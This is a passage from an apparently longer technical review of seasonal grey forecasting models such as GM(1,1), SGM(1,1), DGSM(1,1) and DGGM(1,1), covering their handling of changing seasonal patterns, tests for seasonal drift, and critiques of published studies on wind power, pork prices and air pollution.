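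The first method had a MAPE of 3.86% on the 47 months used for fitting. If its forecast errors are about that large and roughly follow a normal distribution, about one month in six will have an error below 0.96% by chance. The other method's MAPE on the fitting months was 5.54%, which also favours the first method, but these are in-sample errors. The two methods are much closer in mean absolute error on those months, at 0.102 for the first and 0.116 for the other.

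*A novel two stage seasonal grey model for residential electricity* compares grey models with SARIMA on monthly consumption from 2015 to 2020. The MAPE was 14.56% for GM(1,1), 6.51% for SARIMA and 5.95% for a model labelled SGM(1,1). The paper's own model, which adds a correction for earlier forecast errors, reached 4.17%. SGM(1,1) beat SARIMA by about half a percentage point on one series, a much smaller lead than in the soft-drink test.

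Tests on wind power, including one by Zhou and colleagues, have a further complication, because the seasonal pattern itself appears to have changed.

### The pork-price result

Wang and Sun report one of the largest improvements over plain GM(1,1), but seasonal factors contributed almost nothing to the final forecasts. They decomposed China's monthly pork prices up to June 2020 with X-12 and forecast July to December. Their combined method had a MAPE of 6.7%, compared with 8.7% for Holt–Winters, 10.5% for ARIMA and 22.8% for GM(1,1) on the raw prices.

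X-12 gives a factor for each month, but the forecasts do not use these factors. Wang and Sun multiply all six by the same "empirical seasonal factor", calculated from the last two prices:

$$S = 1 + \frac{y_n - y_{n-1}}{10}$$

This constant came to 1.002. Leaving it out raises the MAPE only from 6.71% to 6.76%. The formula also depends on the unit of price. The last two prices differed by 0.02. If the currency unit were one hundredth as large, the difference would be 2 and the constant 1.2, which would raise every forecast by a fifth.

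The gain over plain GM(1,1) must come from the trend. The combined method fits GM(1,1) to the last four months of the X-12 trend, March to June 2020, and projects a fall of 2.2% a month. Judging from its printed equation, plain GM(1,1) also seems to have used four months, but of raw data, and it projects a fall of 4.5% a month. The actual price averaged about 37 from July to September, well above both sets of forecasts, before falling to about 30 in November. The combined method projected the slower decline and had the smaller error.

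X-12 may have helped by keeping part of a seasonal dip out of the trend. Ordinary smoothing might have done the same, but the comparison did not include it. The forecasts contain no seasonal pattern, so the result is evidence about smoothing a very short sample.

A trend estimated from a few months of data can be unreliable. For example, the method's next forecast, a price of 25.82 for January 2021, is 21% below the actual price in December.

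### Why the tests are weak evidence

The tests described here cover about eight series, which is far too few to detect small differences between methods. If one method beats another on 60% of all series, a study would need about 200 series to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Even if five methods are equally good, each has a 36% chance of coming first on at least one of two independent series.

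Most of these studies forecast from one starting point, so a single unusual month or bad trend estimate can affect every error. In the machinery data, the ranking changes easily. Repeating the forecast from later starting points would help and needs no new series. But a grey forecaster with three or four years of data can do this only once or twice, which is another reason to use many series.

**Fit to past data.** Some grey forecasting papers report in-sample error as prominently as forecast error. Tseng and colleagues report that their model had the lowest in-sample error on both series, but among its rivals, good fit was a poor guide to forecast accuracy. On the machinery series, the neural network had the second-best fit and the worst forecasts. Chen, Pei and Zhao (2021) report a more extreme case, in which a different seasonal grey model for industrial electricity use in Zhejiang had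 an error of 0.12% on the fitting data and 6.79% on the test data.

Many grey forecasting papers also grade their models by a ratio called $C$, the standard deviation of the fitting errors divided by the standard deviation of the data. A ratio below 0.35 counts as good if nearly all the errors are also small, and one below 0.5 as qualified. Large seasonal swings increase the denominator, so a model with the same errors gets a better grade on a more seasonal series. The soft-drink GM(1,3) had a ratio of 0.48, and the paper describes its forecasts as accurate, yet its forecast error was 15%.

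Fixed limits for MAPE have a similar fault, because they don't account for how hard a series is to forecast. Hikmah and Kartikasari cite a rule that an error below 5% is excellent, but for machinery in 1997, raising the previous year's values by 4.7% would give an error well below that limit. The error therefore needs to be compared with that of a simple method.

In the later tests with published rankings, the authors' own model ranked first. This can happen without dishonesty, because researchers know their own method best, usually spend more time on it, and have little reason to publish a model that loses. Tseng and colleagues deserve some credit for reporting that SARIMA did best on one of their two series.

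The most useful comparisons to add to these tests would be with last year's value, the same value adjusted for growth, and another trend method applied to the same deseasonalised data. The first two would show whether the series needs a model at all. The third would separate the effect of seasonal adjustment from that of the grey equation, because both methods would use the same seasonal factors. None of the grey tests described here includes the third comparison, so they can support deseasonalising before fitting GM(1,1) but give little support for choosing GM(1,1) once the data are deseasonalised.

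### Forecasting-competition data

Testing a new method on data from public forecasting competitions avoids most of these problems. The competitions provide many series that the method's developer did not choose, along with a fixed test period and published results for standard methods. Miller and Williams, for example, tested shrinkage on the monthly M3 series.

Nobody appears to have published a comparable test of deseasonalised GM(1,1). The largest set of competition data that I know of being used for a grey model is Gao's (2021) data set for *Parameter optimization for the nonlinear grey Bernoulli model*, which contains 143 series from the later M4 competition. All of them are yearly, so there is no seasonal pattern to remove.

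Wu, Liu and Yang, in *Grey double exponential smoothing model and its application on pig price forecasting*, use six yearly series from the M3 competition. Their model adds the grey accumulation step to exponential smoothing, and they report GM(1,1) results for only one of the six series. GM(1,1) had the lowest MAPE on that series, at 3.5% against 3.7% for ARIMA. The other comparison models also vary by series, with ARIMA appearing on four, a neural network on three and a naive forecast on one. With only six series and a changing set of comparison models, the study loses most of the advantage of using competition data.

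A computer could process all the monthly M3 series in minutes, so computing time does not explain the gap in the research. Cutting the series to their last three or four years before fitting would also test the most important claim made for grey models, that they do well when data are scarce.

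## What happens to the forecast when the seasonal pattern changes?

Reseasonalising assumes stable seasonality, meaning that the seasonal factors are the same every year, including the forecast years. If the pattern changes, the forecast is wrong even if the grey model predicts the trend exactly.

### The cost of a wrong factor

Write $L$ for the true level in a forecast period and $f$ for the true seasonal factor, with hats for the forecaster's values. Leaving out the irregular part, the actual value is $Lf$ and the forecast is $\hat L \hat f$, so the relative error is

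$$\frac{\hat L \hat f}{L f} - 1 = (1 + \lambda)\,\frac{\hat f}{f} - 1, \qquad \text{where } \lambda = \frac{\hat L}{L} - 1$$

is the relative error in the trend. With a perfect trend $\lambda$ is zero, and the error is simply $\hat f / f - 1$. A factor that is 10% too high makes the forecast 10% too high.

The twelve-quarter example had true factors of 0.80, 1.10, 1.30 and 0.80. Suppose that in year 4 they become 0.95, 1.10, 1.15 and 0.80, which still average 1. The next table gives forecasts made with the true level and the true old factors.

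| Year 4 | True level | New factor | Actual value | Old factor | Forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | 142.6 | 0.95 | 135.4 | 0.80 | 114.1 | −15.8% |
| Q2 | 146.9 | 1.10 | 161.5 | 1.10 | 161.5 | 0.0% |
| Q3 | 151.3 | 1.15 | 173.9 | 1.30 | 196.6 | +13.0% |
| Q4 | 155.8 | 0.80 | 124.6 | 0.80 | 124.6 | 0.0% |

The MAPE is 7.2%. The four-step procedure's actual forecasts, which have small errors in both trend and factors, would have a MAPE of 7.5%, compared with 0.3% when the pattern held.

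A better trend model cannot remove these errors. The forecast level would have to be 19% too high to get the first quarter right with a factor of 0.80, and 12% too low to get the third quarter right. No smooth curve can do both and still be correct in the other two quarters.

A new seasonal pattern hardly affects the forecast of the annual total. The four forecasts add up to 596.9 and the actual values to 595.6, a difference of 0.2%. As long as the factors still average 1, a new pattern mostly moves activity from one season to another, which matters much more for a production schedule than for an annual budget.

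Errors in the trend and the seasonal factor can also cancel. If the trend value is 10% too low and the factor is 10% too high, the forecast is 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99 times the correct value, an error of only 1%. An accurate forecast for one quarter is therefore poor evidence that the quarter's factor is right.

### How slowly averages adapt

If the new pattern lasts, re-estimating the factors will eventually correct them. The table below adds years with the new pattern to the example's three years of old data. It assumes that the forecaster keeps all the data and, for simplicity, that each ratio equals the true factor for its year.

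| Years of new pattern | Q1, mean | Q1, median | Q3, mean | Q3, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 1.26 | 1.30 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 1.24 | 1.30 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.23 | 1.23 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 1.21 | 1.15 |
| True factor | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.15 | 1.15 |

The mean of the seasonal ratios moves a little every year and is still 4 to 6% off after five years. The median does not respond to the change until half of the ratios reflect the new pattern, then adjusts fully within a year. The third quarter lags behind the first because its latest ratio needs another half-year of data.

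After one year of the new pattern, the full calculation gives a slightly worse first-quarter factor, 0.835 instead of 0.85, because the centred averages around the change mix quarters from the old and new patterns.

If the seasonal pattern drifts gradually, the mean and the median lag by the same amount. When the data end with a complete year, a factor averaged from $J$ ratios lags the forecast year by $(J+1)/2$ years in the first two quarters and $(J+3)/2$ years in the last two. Five years of data give four ratios per quarter, so the lag is 2.5 or 3.5 years. A factor that moves by one percentage point a year will then be off by 2.5 or 3.5 points.

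Using fewer years reduces this lag but lets in more noise. With noise $\sigma$ in each ratio and a drift of $\delta$ a year, the expected squared error of a factor in the first half of the year is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{J} + \left(\delta\,\frac{J+1}{2}\right)^2$$

With a drift of one point a year, the best number of ratios is two if the noise is 3% and four if it is 6%. These correspond to three and five years of data, about what grey forecasters usually have. A short sample makes the seasonal factors noisy, but it also limits how out of date they can be.

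### China's wind power, quarter by quarter

The first-quarter error in Zhou and colleagues' wind-power forecasts grew from 12% in 2016 to 31% in 2018. This suggests a changing seasonal pattern as well as the two causes already described, which are growth absorbed into the seasonal factors and a fitted trend that was too low. We can separate the three causes using the published test data.

The twelve actual values from 2016 to 2018 give eight ratios to the centred moving average. The trend error is the forecast level divided by this average. The factor error has two parts. The first is the published factor divided by the same factor with growth removed (0.985, 1.115, 0.821 and 1.078 for the four quarters), which measures the growth that season averages absorb. The second is the growth-free factor divided by the observed ratio, which measures the change in pattern. Multiplying the trend error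 by these two parts gives the total error.

| Quarter | Observed ratio | Factor used | Trend error | Absorbed growth | Changed pattern | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 Q3 | 0.79 | 0.84 | −6.5% | +2.2% | +4.5% | −0.2% |
| 2016 Q4 | 1.05 | 1.15 | −7.9% | +6.9% | +2.4% | +0.8% |
| 2017 Q1 | 1.03 | 0.92 | −8.9% | −6.7% | −4.3% | −18.7% |
| 2017 Q2 | 1.08 | 1.09 | −10.7% | −2.4% | +3.0% | −10.3% |
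| 2017 Q3 | 0.81 | 0.84 | −14.0% | +2.2% | +1.6% | −10.7% |
| 2017 Q4 | 1.05 | 1.15 | −16.0% | +6.9% | +2.9% | −7.6% |
| 2018 Q1 | 1.12 | 0.92 | −15.5% | −6.7% | −12.4% | −31.0% |
| 2018 Q2 | 1.06 | 1.09 | −13.8% | −2.4% | +5.6% | −11.1% |

The trend is the largest source of error in every row. The fitted curve grows by about 20% a year, while actual output rose by 29% from 2016 to 2017 and by 21% from 2017 to 2018. The first-quarter forecasts were so bad because all three errors have the same sign and add up.

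A changed seasonal pattern matters much less before 2018. In the first six rows it accounts for errors of 2 to 5%, which ordinary noise could produce. In the first quarter of 2018, however, output was 12% above the moving average, while the growth-free factor implied it would be slightly below. Perfectly correcting only the published trend would still have left the forecast 18% too low, and perfectly correcting only the published factor would have left it 15.5% too low.

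Sui and Qian's first-quarter factor rose from 0.99 to 1.03 once they had data into 2021, which suggests that the strong first quarter of 2018 was partly a lasting change. The 2018 ratio alone could not show this. If both factors are simple averages, the ratios added in between must average about 1.07. That would mean first quarters had become stronger, and that 2018 was high even compared with the new level.

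This would have been hard to foresee at the end of 2015. All six models that Zhou and colleagues compared, including SARIMA and a neural network, underestimated the first quarter of 2018 by 14% to 38%.

### Gradual drift

Seasonal patterns often change slowly because habits, technology or institutions do. The textbook section *Classical decomposition* gives the example of electricity demand, whose seasonal pattern changed as air conditioning spread. It says fixed seasonal factors are reasonable for many series but not for some longer ones.

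Canova and Ghysels (1994), in *Changes in seasonal patterns*, found that the seasonal patterns of most of the aggregate American economic series they examined drifted. For example, money supply growth in the second quarter trended upwards over several decades, while growth in the other quarters did not. They suggest this happened because income tax, which Americans pay in the second quarter, had become a larger share of income. They also found that in three industries the seasonal pattern of employment seemed to move only during recessions, perhaps because firms gave workers longer holidays when demand was weak.

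They then compared forecasts from a model with slowly changing seasonal coefficients and a model with constant ones. The changing coefficients reduced mean squared forecast error by about 10% on average, or about 5% in RMSE, but the reduction varied widely. In their printed results, the reduction in mean squared error averaged about 4% for seven quarterly aggregates and 26% for the output, shipments and prices of the machinery industry.

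The constant coefficients in this test came from long samples, 1951 to 1976 for the quarterly series. A grey forecaster with four years of data already leaves out the distant past, so the gain from modelling drift explicitly would probably be smaller.

Factors can also drift when the seasonal amounts stay the same. If the season adds a fixed amount $S$ to a level $T$, the factor is $1 + S/T$, which moves towards 1 as the level rises and away from 1 as it falls. The air-pollution data of Zhou and colleagues may be an example. Their third-quarter factor for Changzhou was 0.68, or 0.69 after removing the trend that season averages absorb. By the third quarter of 2018, the level had fallen from an average of about 95 in the fitting years to 71, and the ratio was 0.59. A fixed seasonal amount would also have given 0.59 at that level.

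The forecast for that quarter was 12.6% too high, although the forecast level was within 2% of the moving average. The other quarters support this explanation less clearly, because the first-quarter ratio also moved further from 1 but the fourth-quarter ratio did not. Additive adjustment avoids this drift when the seasonal swings stay the same size.

### Sudden breaks

The pandemic showed how quickly a long-established seasonal pattern can disappear. In *Time-Varying Multi-Seasonal ARMA Models*, Fagerberg, Villani and Kohn (2026) studied monthly air passenger numbers between New York's JFK airport and Miami from January 1990 to July 2024. In their model, part of each month's forecast error carries over to the figures 12 and 24 months later, and the strength of both links can change over time.

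The 12-month and 24-month links were both essentially constant for three decades, then fell towards zero during the pandemic. Afterwards the 12-month link seemed to be returning to its old strength, while the 24-month link stayed near zero. About a year of post-pandemic data was too little to show whether the old pattern would return in full. The date of the break was also uncertain, because a second statistical method put the main change before the pandemic.

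This evidence comes from one air route, but the companion paper *Time-Varying Multi-Seasonal AR Models* (Fagerberg, Villani and Kohn, 2024) finds something similar in more than a century of American industrial production. The otherwise strong seasonal pattern almost vanished in the Great Depression and was markedly different during the pandemic.

A grey model can test well before the seasonal pattern changes and still forecast poorly afterwards. Wang, Wang and Wu (2021), in *A new seasonal cycle GM (1,1) model and its application*, fitted a grey model with a seasonal index to China's quarterly railway passengers for 2014 to 2018. Its MAPE for 2019 was 1.32%, well below that of the other methods they tried. For 2020 they had to add a "disturbance factor" to allow for the epidemic. A single factor of this kind can lower the whole year's forecast, but it cannot change each quarter's share of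 passengers.

A break also causes trouble afterwards, because the unusual year stays in the data. Even a fall in the level alone can look like a seasonal pattern. Suppose a quarterly series with no seasonal pattern stands at 100 up to the first quarter of one year, then drops to 50 and stays there. The centred average starts falling before the data do and continues falling afterwards, so the ratios for the four quarters around the drop are 1.07, 1.23, 0.73 and 0.89, although every true factor is 1. If each season also has three normal ratios, the mean gives a first-quarter factor of 1.06 and a second-quarter factor of 0.94.

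The median gives 1 for both, so its slow response to change is an advantage when the disturbance is temporary. With only two ratios per season, the median doesn't protect against the disturbance, so the forecaster has to leave out the affected ratios by hand, which may leave only one ratio for some seasons. This is the right choice only if the old pattern returns, and the forecaster can't tell that from the data until a year or two later.

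### Moving holidays

When a holiday moves to a different month, the seasonal pattern changes too, but the forecaster can predict this from the calendar. Dagum's *Time-Series Modeling and Decomposition* therefore treats moving holidays as a separate component from the season.

Suppose the Chinese New Year takes 30% off output in the month it falls in, and January and February are otherwise normal. If the holiday fell in each month equally often in the past, both estimated seasonal factors are 0.85. Next year the true factor will be 0.70 in the holiday month and 1 in the other, so the forecast will be 21% too high in the holiday month and 15% too low in the other. The errors will be the same size the year after, though the months may swap, and the forecast total for the two months will be correct in both years.

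A forecaster with enough years of data can estimate separate factors for years when the holiday falls in January and years when it falls in February. With only three or four years, forecasting the two months together and then splitting the total according to the calendar is safer.

The Chinese New Year doesn't cause this problem in quarterly data, because it always falls between late January and late February and so stays in the first quarter. Easter still can, because it may fall in March or April, which are in different quarters.

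### Looking for changes before forecasting

The simplest check is to plot each season's ratios over the years as a separate line. Canova and Ghysels plot growth rates this way. Roughly level lines suggest a stable pattern, while lines that slope, converge or cross suggest a changing one. A moving holiday makes the lines for two neighbouring months mirror each other.

In a short series, however, a slope has to be steep before it stands out from the noise. The standard error of a straight-line slope through $J$ yearly ratios is

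$$\text{SE}(\text{slope}) = \sigma\,\sqrt{\frac{12}{J(J^2-1)}}$$

With 3% noise and four ratios, the standard error of the drift is 1.3 points a year, so a drift must reach about 2.7 points a year to be twice its standard error. A drift of that size puts the average factor 7 to 9 points out of date. With five years of data, a drift large enough to make the forecast badly wrong can therefore go undetected. With nine ratios, a drift of only 0.8 points a year is twice its standard error.

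**The X-11 test for moving seasonality.** Seasonal-adjustment programs offer a formal test, which JDemetra+'s *Evolutive seasonality test (Moving seasonality test)* sets out. For multiplicative data it takes the distance of each ratio $r_{is}$ from 1, in year $i$ and season $s$, and splits it into a year effect, a season effect and a remainder:

$$|r_{is} - 1| = b_i + c_s + e_{is}$$

The null hypothesis is that all the year effects $b_i$ are equal, meaning that the swings are equally large every year. With $N$ complete years and a seasonal period of $m$, the test statistic is

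$$F = \frac{S_B^2/(N-1)}{S_R^2/[(N-1)(m-1)]}$$

where $S_B^2$ is the variation between years and $S_R^2$ is the variation left over. A large $F$ is evidence of change.

(JDemetra+ gives different degrees of freedom in its text from those in its formula. The formula is right. A forum post, *Question about X11*, shows output for a quarterly series with 32 and 96 degrees of freedom, which fits 33 complete years.)

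That series had more than three decades of data, and its $F$ of 1.56 was almost significant at the 5% level. To reach that level, $F$ would have to exceed 5.1 with three complete years of quarterly ratios, or 10.1 with two. Three years of raw data give only one complete calendar year of ratios, so the test cannot run unless the software fills in the missing ratios at the ends of the series.

The test also measures only the size of the swings. If the peak moves from one quarter to another, the average distance from 1 may stay the same. For wind power, the average distance was almost the same for the growth-free factors for 2011 to 2015 (0.097) and the four ratios from mid-2017 to mid-2018 (0.105), although the first quarter had gone from slightly below the level to 12% above it.

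SAS's *Combined Test for the Presence of Identifiable Seasonality* combines a test for moving seasonality with tests for a stable pattern, because seasonal factors that change too much from year to year can distort the adjusted series. Forecasters can likewise benefit from knowing whether the repeating part of the pattern is large compared with the changing part.

The Canova–Hansen test checks the hypothesis that a seasonal pattern is constant against the alternative that it wanders permanently. In *Are Seasonal Patterns Constant over Time?*, Canova and Hansen (1995) applied the test to three sets of seasonal series and rejected a constant pattern in most cases.

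The idea is easiest to see for a single season in a series without a trend. Let $e_i$ be the deviation of that season's value in year $i$ from its average over all $J$ years. If the pattern is stable, positive and negative deviations alternate at random and their running total stays near zero. If the pattern drifts, deviations of the same sign come together and the running total moves far away. The statistic measures the size of these running totals:

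$$L_s = \frac{1}{J^2\,\hat\sigma_s^2}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{j} e_i\right)^2$$

where $\hat\sigma_s^2$ is the average squared deviation. In large samples, a value above about 0.47 is significant at the 5% level.

With four years of data, the statistic can never reach the usual critical value. A steady drift has deviations proportional to −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. The running totals are −1.5, −2, −1.5 and 0, which gives $L_s$ = 8.5/(16 × 1.25) = 0.425. No other set of four values gives more than 0.43, so a forecaster who used the usual critical value would always conclude that the season was stable. With five years, a steady drift gives 0.52, so the test can detect it only if there is almost no noise.

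*Numerical distribution functions for seasonal stability tests* (Díaz-Emparanza and Moral, 2014) corrects this fault by providing a way to compute critical values for any sample size, but it cannot add the information that four observations lack. Caner's *A Locally Optimal Seasonal Unit-Root Test* proposes a rival test that detects change more reliably in simulations, though it is limited to the same few years of data.

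Tests can miss a change in the seasonal pattern even when the series is long. Canova and Ghysels tried their own tests, which are deliberately cautious, on simulated series of 160 quarters. When one season's average shifted by five times the standard deviation of the noise, the test for individual quarters detected the shift in at most 53% of the simulations. It detected a shift of one standard deviation in about 1%. A test that finds no change is therefore weak evidence that the pattern is stable, especially when the series is short.

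### Averaging the ratios or using the latest one

The tests can rarely show whether the seasonal pattern has changed, so the forecaster may have to choose between old and recent ratios without knowing. According to OTexts' *Forecasting with decomposition*, the usual practice is to repeat the last year of the estimated seasonal component, assuming that it changes very slowly or not at all. If the estimates can vary from year to year, this gives more weight to recent data than averaging over all the years does.

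The extreme version uses only the latest ratio for each season. If the pattern is in fact stable, that raises the RMSE of the forecast by 26% compared with an average of four ratios, leaving aside errors in the trend. If a factor changed by $\Delta$ just before the latest ratio, the latest ratio is better on average when

$$|\Delta| > \sigma\sqrt{\frac{J}{J-1}}$$

With four ratios and 3% noise, a seasonal change of 3.5 percentage points is enough to justify relying on the latest year's ratio. A known cause, such as a new tariff or a factory that has moved its summer shutdown, can therefore be reason to do so even when the ratios alone are not. Without such a cause, a latest ratio 3.5 points from the earlier average is weak evidence of a change, because 3% noise alone produces a gap at least that large about three times in ten.

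## Which grey models build the season in or let it vary?

Whether a forecaster uses old or recent ratios, they must still choose one set of seasonal factors for the year ahead. Some grey models let the factors change over time, fit a separate trend to each season, or include the seasonal pattern in the grey equation. Most of these changes add parameters, and a short series has enough data to estimate only a few. Deseasonalised GM(1,1) already needs five for quarterly data: $a$, $b$ and three free factors. The table gives the number of parameters in each model's basic version.

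| Model | Assumption about the season | Quarterly | Monthly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed factors, then GM(1,1) | Same ratios to the level every year | 5 | 13 |
| Factors on straight lines, then GM(1,1) | Ratios drift steadily | 8 | 24 |
| One GM(1,1) per season | Each season grows at its own rate | 8 | 24 |
| Rolling one-year totals | Last year's pattern repeats | 2 | 2 |
| Seasonal constants in the equation | Same amounts every year | 5 | 13 |
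| One sine and one cosine term | Same smooth wave every year | 4 | 4 |
| The same wave with changing amplitude | Wave grows or shrinks steadily | 6 | 6 |

### Factors that move from year to year

The smallest change to the four-step procedure is to give each observation its own factor $f_i$, so that the same quarter can have different factors in different years. The running total and the forecast become

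$$x_s^{(1)}(k) = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{x^{(0)}(i)}{f_i}, \qquad \hat x^{(0)}(n+h) = \hat f_{n+h}\,\hat d(n+h)$$

where $\hat d$ is the GM(1,1) forecast of the deseasonalised series. The difficulty lies in $\hat f_{n+h}$, the factor for a year that has not happened yet.

Sui and Qian report that in 2020 Wang, Wang and Li replaced the static seasonal factors of SGM(1,1) with dynamic ones to forecast industrial use of solar energy. Sui and Qian kept the factors fixed in their own model but left changing seasonal effects for future work.

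One simple way to update a factor, which Holt–Winters also uses, is to move it part of the way towards each new ratio $r$:

$$f_{\text{new}} = f_{\text{old}} + \gamma\,(r - f_{\text{old}})$$

Suppose a first-quarter factor changes from 0.80 to 0.95, as in the earlier example. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the estimate reaches 0.88, 0.91 and 0.93 after one, two and three years, while the mean of all the ratios reaches only 0.89 by the third year. But the updated factor is about as noisy as an average of three ratios, however long the series is.

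Updating follows a drift but does not project it forward. Cheng and Liu do project it in the second version of their model, with multipliers of the form $D_i = d_s + h_s i$. Extrapolating a line from a few ratios is risky. With $J$ ratios, noise $\sigma$ and a forecast one year past the last ratio, the variance of the extrapolated factor is

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{2(2J+1)}{J(J-1)}$$

With four ratios, the line's standard error is $1.22\sigma$, against $0.5\sigma$ for their average, but the average is biased if the factor drifts. The line has the smaller expected squared error only if the true drift is larger than the standard error of the estimated drift. With four ratios and 6% noise, that means a drift of more than 2.7 percentage points a year.

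Yao and Mao (2022), in *Electric supply and demand forecasting using seasonal grey model based on PSO-SVR*, estimate the changing seasonal factors with support vector regression, then fit a grey model to the adjusted series and reseasonalise its forecasts. The method beat the comparison models on both hourly and monthly electricity data. Hourly data can supply hundreds of daily cycles to learn from, but two ratios per month are too few for any learning method to predict how a factor will change.

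Zhu, Dang and Ding (2021), in *Forecasting air quality in China using novel self-adaptive seasonal grey forecasting models*, built "self-adaptive" seasonal factors into three grey models and forecast air quality in all of China's provinces. The forecasts were better than those from SARIMA and from the same grey models without seasonal factors. This supports seasonal adjustment, but without a comparison with ordinary fixed factors, it doesn't show that the adaptive ones were an improvement.

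### One model per season, or one total per cycle

The data grouping model DGGM(1,1) needs no seasonal factors. It splits a quarterly series into four yearly series, one for each quarter, and fits GM(1,1) to each:

$$x_q^{(0)}(j) + a_q\,z_q^{(1)}(j) = b_q, \qquad q = 1, 2, 3, 4$$

where $j$ counts years. A season can therefore grow faster than the others, which amounts to letting its factor drift along an exponential curve. The price is two parameters per season, each pair estimated from one observation a year. Zhou and colleagues put the minimum at four full years, because each GM(1,1) needs four points.

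A single growth rate shared across the seasons can be estimated much more precisely than a separate rate for each season. With 6% noise and five years of data, a growth rate estimated from one quarter's five values has a standard error of about 1.9 points a year, compared with about 0.9 points for a rate estimated from all twenty quarters. This error compounds over the forecast, so three years past the end of the sample, the separate growth rate alone contributes an error of about 9%.

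Xia and Wong (2014), in *A seasonal discrete grey forecasting model for fashion retailing*, went the other way and removed the season by summing over it. "Cycle truncation accumulation" replaces the ordinary running total, which grows without limit, with a rolling total one seasonal period long:

$$y(k) = x^{(0)}(k) + x^{(0)}(k+1) + \dots + x^{(0)}(k+m-1)$$

Every such total contains each season once, so the totals are smooth enough for a grey model. Neighbouring totals differ only in the observation that enters and the one that leaves, which gives the forecast:

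$$\hat x^{(0)}(k+m) = x^{(0)}(k) + \left[\hat y(k+1) - \hat y(k)\right]$$

The forecast is the value from a year earlier plus a smooth increase. Because the increase doesn't depend on the season, a peak quarter and a slack quarter rise by nearly the same amount. Last year's noise also passes straight into the forecast.

In the twelve-quarter example, an exponential curve through the nine rolling totals grows by 3.1% a quarter. The forecasts for year 4 are 117.3, 160.8, 192.3 and 128.8, with a MAPE of 2.2%, compared with 11.1% for repeating last year's values. The four-step procedure has a lower MAPE (0.3%) because the example's seasonal swings grow with the level.

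Xia and Wong designed their model for fashion shops with short and patchy sales records. On data from three retailers, selling expensive, mid-priced and basic clothes, it outperformed the other methods they tried. The model has two parameters and copies last year's pattern, which is sensible when records are short and patchy.

### Seasonal constants inside the equation

DGSM(1,1), the model that Zhou and colleagues proposed, keeps one growth parameter but gives each season its own constant:

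$$x^{(1)}(k+1) = \alpha\,x^{(1)}(k) + \beta_{s(k+1)}$$

Here $s(k+1)$ is the season of observation $k+1$. One least-squares regression estimates $\alpha$ and all the constants together. Because every season has its own constant, the growth estimate in effect depends only on comparisons between the same quarter in different years, so the rise from a weak first quarter to a strong fourth one does not count as a trend. For the repeating series 80, 90, 110, 120, the regression gives $\alpha = 1$, constants equal to the four observations, and exact forecasts, whereas GM(1,1) produced growth or decline depending on the starting quarter.

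Zhou and colleagues argue that models based on preprocessed data cannot account for dynamic seasonal characteristics, which might suggest that the season can change in theirs. It cannot. Subtracting the equation for one period from the equation for the next gives

$$x^{(0)}(k+1) = \alpha\,x^{(0)}(k) + \beta_{s(k+1)} - \beta_{s(k)}$$

and, for $\alpha \neq 1$, every solution has the form

$$\hat x^{(0)}(k) = C\alpha^k + p_{s(k)}, \qquad \sum_{s=1}^{m} p_s = 0$$

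The DGSM(1,1) forecast is an exponential trend plus a fixed amount for each season, so its seasonality is additive. The model has the same number of parameters as deseasonalised GM(1,1).

In the published air-pollution forecasts for Changzhou, DGSM(1,1) gives levels between 41 and 96 for the four quarters of 2018 and lowers each by almost the same amount, 6.9 to 7.5, for 2019. SGM(1,1), which has multiplicative factors, lowers its largest quarterly forecast by 9.6 and its smallest by 5.0.

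Whether a model treats seasonal effects as amounts or ratios can matter more than how it estimates them. When fitted to the twelve-quarter example, DGSM(1,1) has $\alpha = 1.032$ and forecasts 119.8, 160.5, 189.2 and 132.9, with a MAPE of 4.0%. Its forecasts are too high in the slack quarters and too low at the peak because it averages three years' seasonal swings and does not let them grow.

### The test errors of Zhou and colleagues

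Zhou and colleagues compared six models on China's wind power (20 quarters for fitting, 12 for testing), air pollution in Changzhou (16 and 8 quarters) and China's natural gas consumption (108 and 12 months). SFGM(1,1) is an older fixed-factor model that differs from SGM(1,1) only in how it calculates the factors. The table gives the MAPE on the test data, with the MAPE on the fitting data in brackets.

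| Model | Wind power | Air pollution | Natural gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| DGSM(1,1) | 9.0% (6.0%) | 6.7% (4.3%) | 5.6% (7.3%) |
| SFGM(1,1) | 10.1% (6.8%) | 8.4% (5.5%) | 6.1% (7.4%) |
| SGM(1,1) | 10.1% (6.8%) | 8.5% (5.4%) | 6.1% (7.2%) |
| DGGM(1,1) | 10.9% (3.1%) | 10.9% (3.3%) | 9.2% (5.0%) |
| SARIMA | 19.8% (4.6%) | 7.9% (10.1%) | 7.0% (7.4%) |
| Neural network | 19.4% (6.4%) | 18.5% (6.6%) | 8.7% (7.8%) |

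In all three cases, DGGM(1,1) fitted the past best but had the worst forecasts of the grey models. Its good fit is partly an artefact, because GM(1,1) reproduces its first observation exactly. The grouped DGGM(1,1) therefore has one zero error per season, and these zeros make up a quarter of the air-pollution sample. Leaving out such automatic zeros raises its fitting error there from 3.3% to 4.4%, close to the 4.6% of DGSM(1,1).

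For wind power, the grouped model estimated yearly growth of 24% for first quarters, 22% for second, 15% for third and 17% for fourth. Its average test error was 4.9% in the first and second quarters and 16.8% in the third and fourth. Of the six models, it came closest to the unusually strong first quarter of 2018. But third-quarter output grew by about 25% a year between 2016 and 2018, well above the model's estimate. Letting growth vary by quarter helped the model capture a real change in the first quarter, but also led it to project a third-quarter slowdown that did not happen.

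DGSM(1,1) is consistently but only slightly more accurate than the fixed-factor models, and much of its lead comes from keeping growth out of the seasonal factors. For wind power, its whole lead over SGM(1,1) comes from the first quarter, where its average error was 11.6% against 20.4% for SGM(1,1). In the other nine test quarters, SGM(1,1) did better, at 6.7% against 8.2%. Its first-quarter factor was too low because season averages absorb growth, a problem that joint estimation avoids. Dividing that growth out of the fixed factors closes more than a third of the gap.

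One of DGSM(1,1)'s smallest errors is also misleading. Its forecast for the third quarter of 2017 was only 0.3% off because a trend about 12% too low offset a seasonal dip that was much too shallow.

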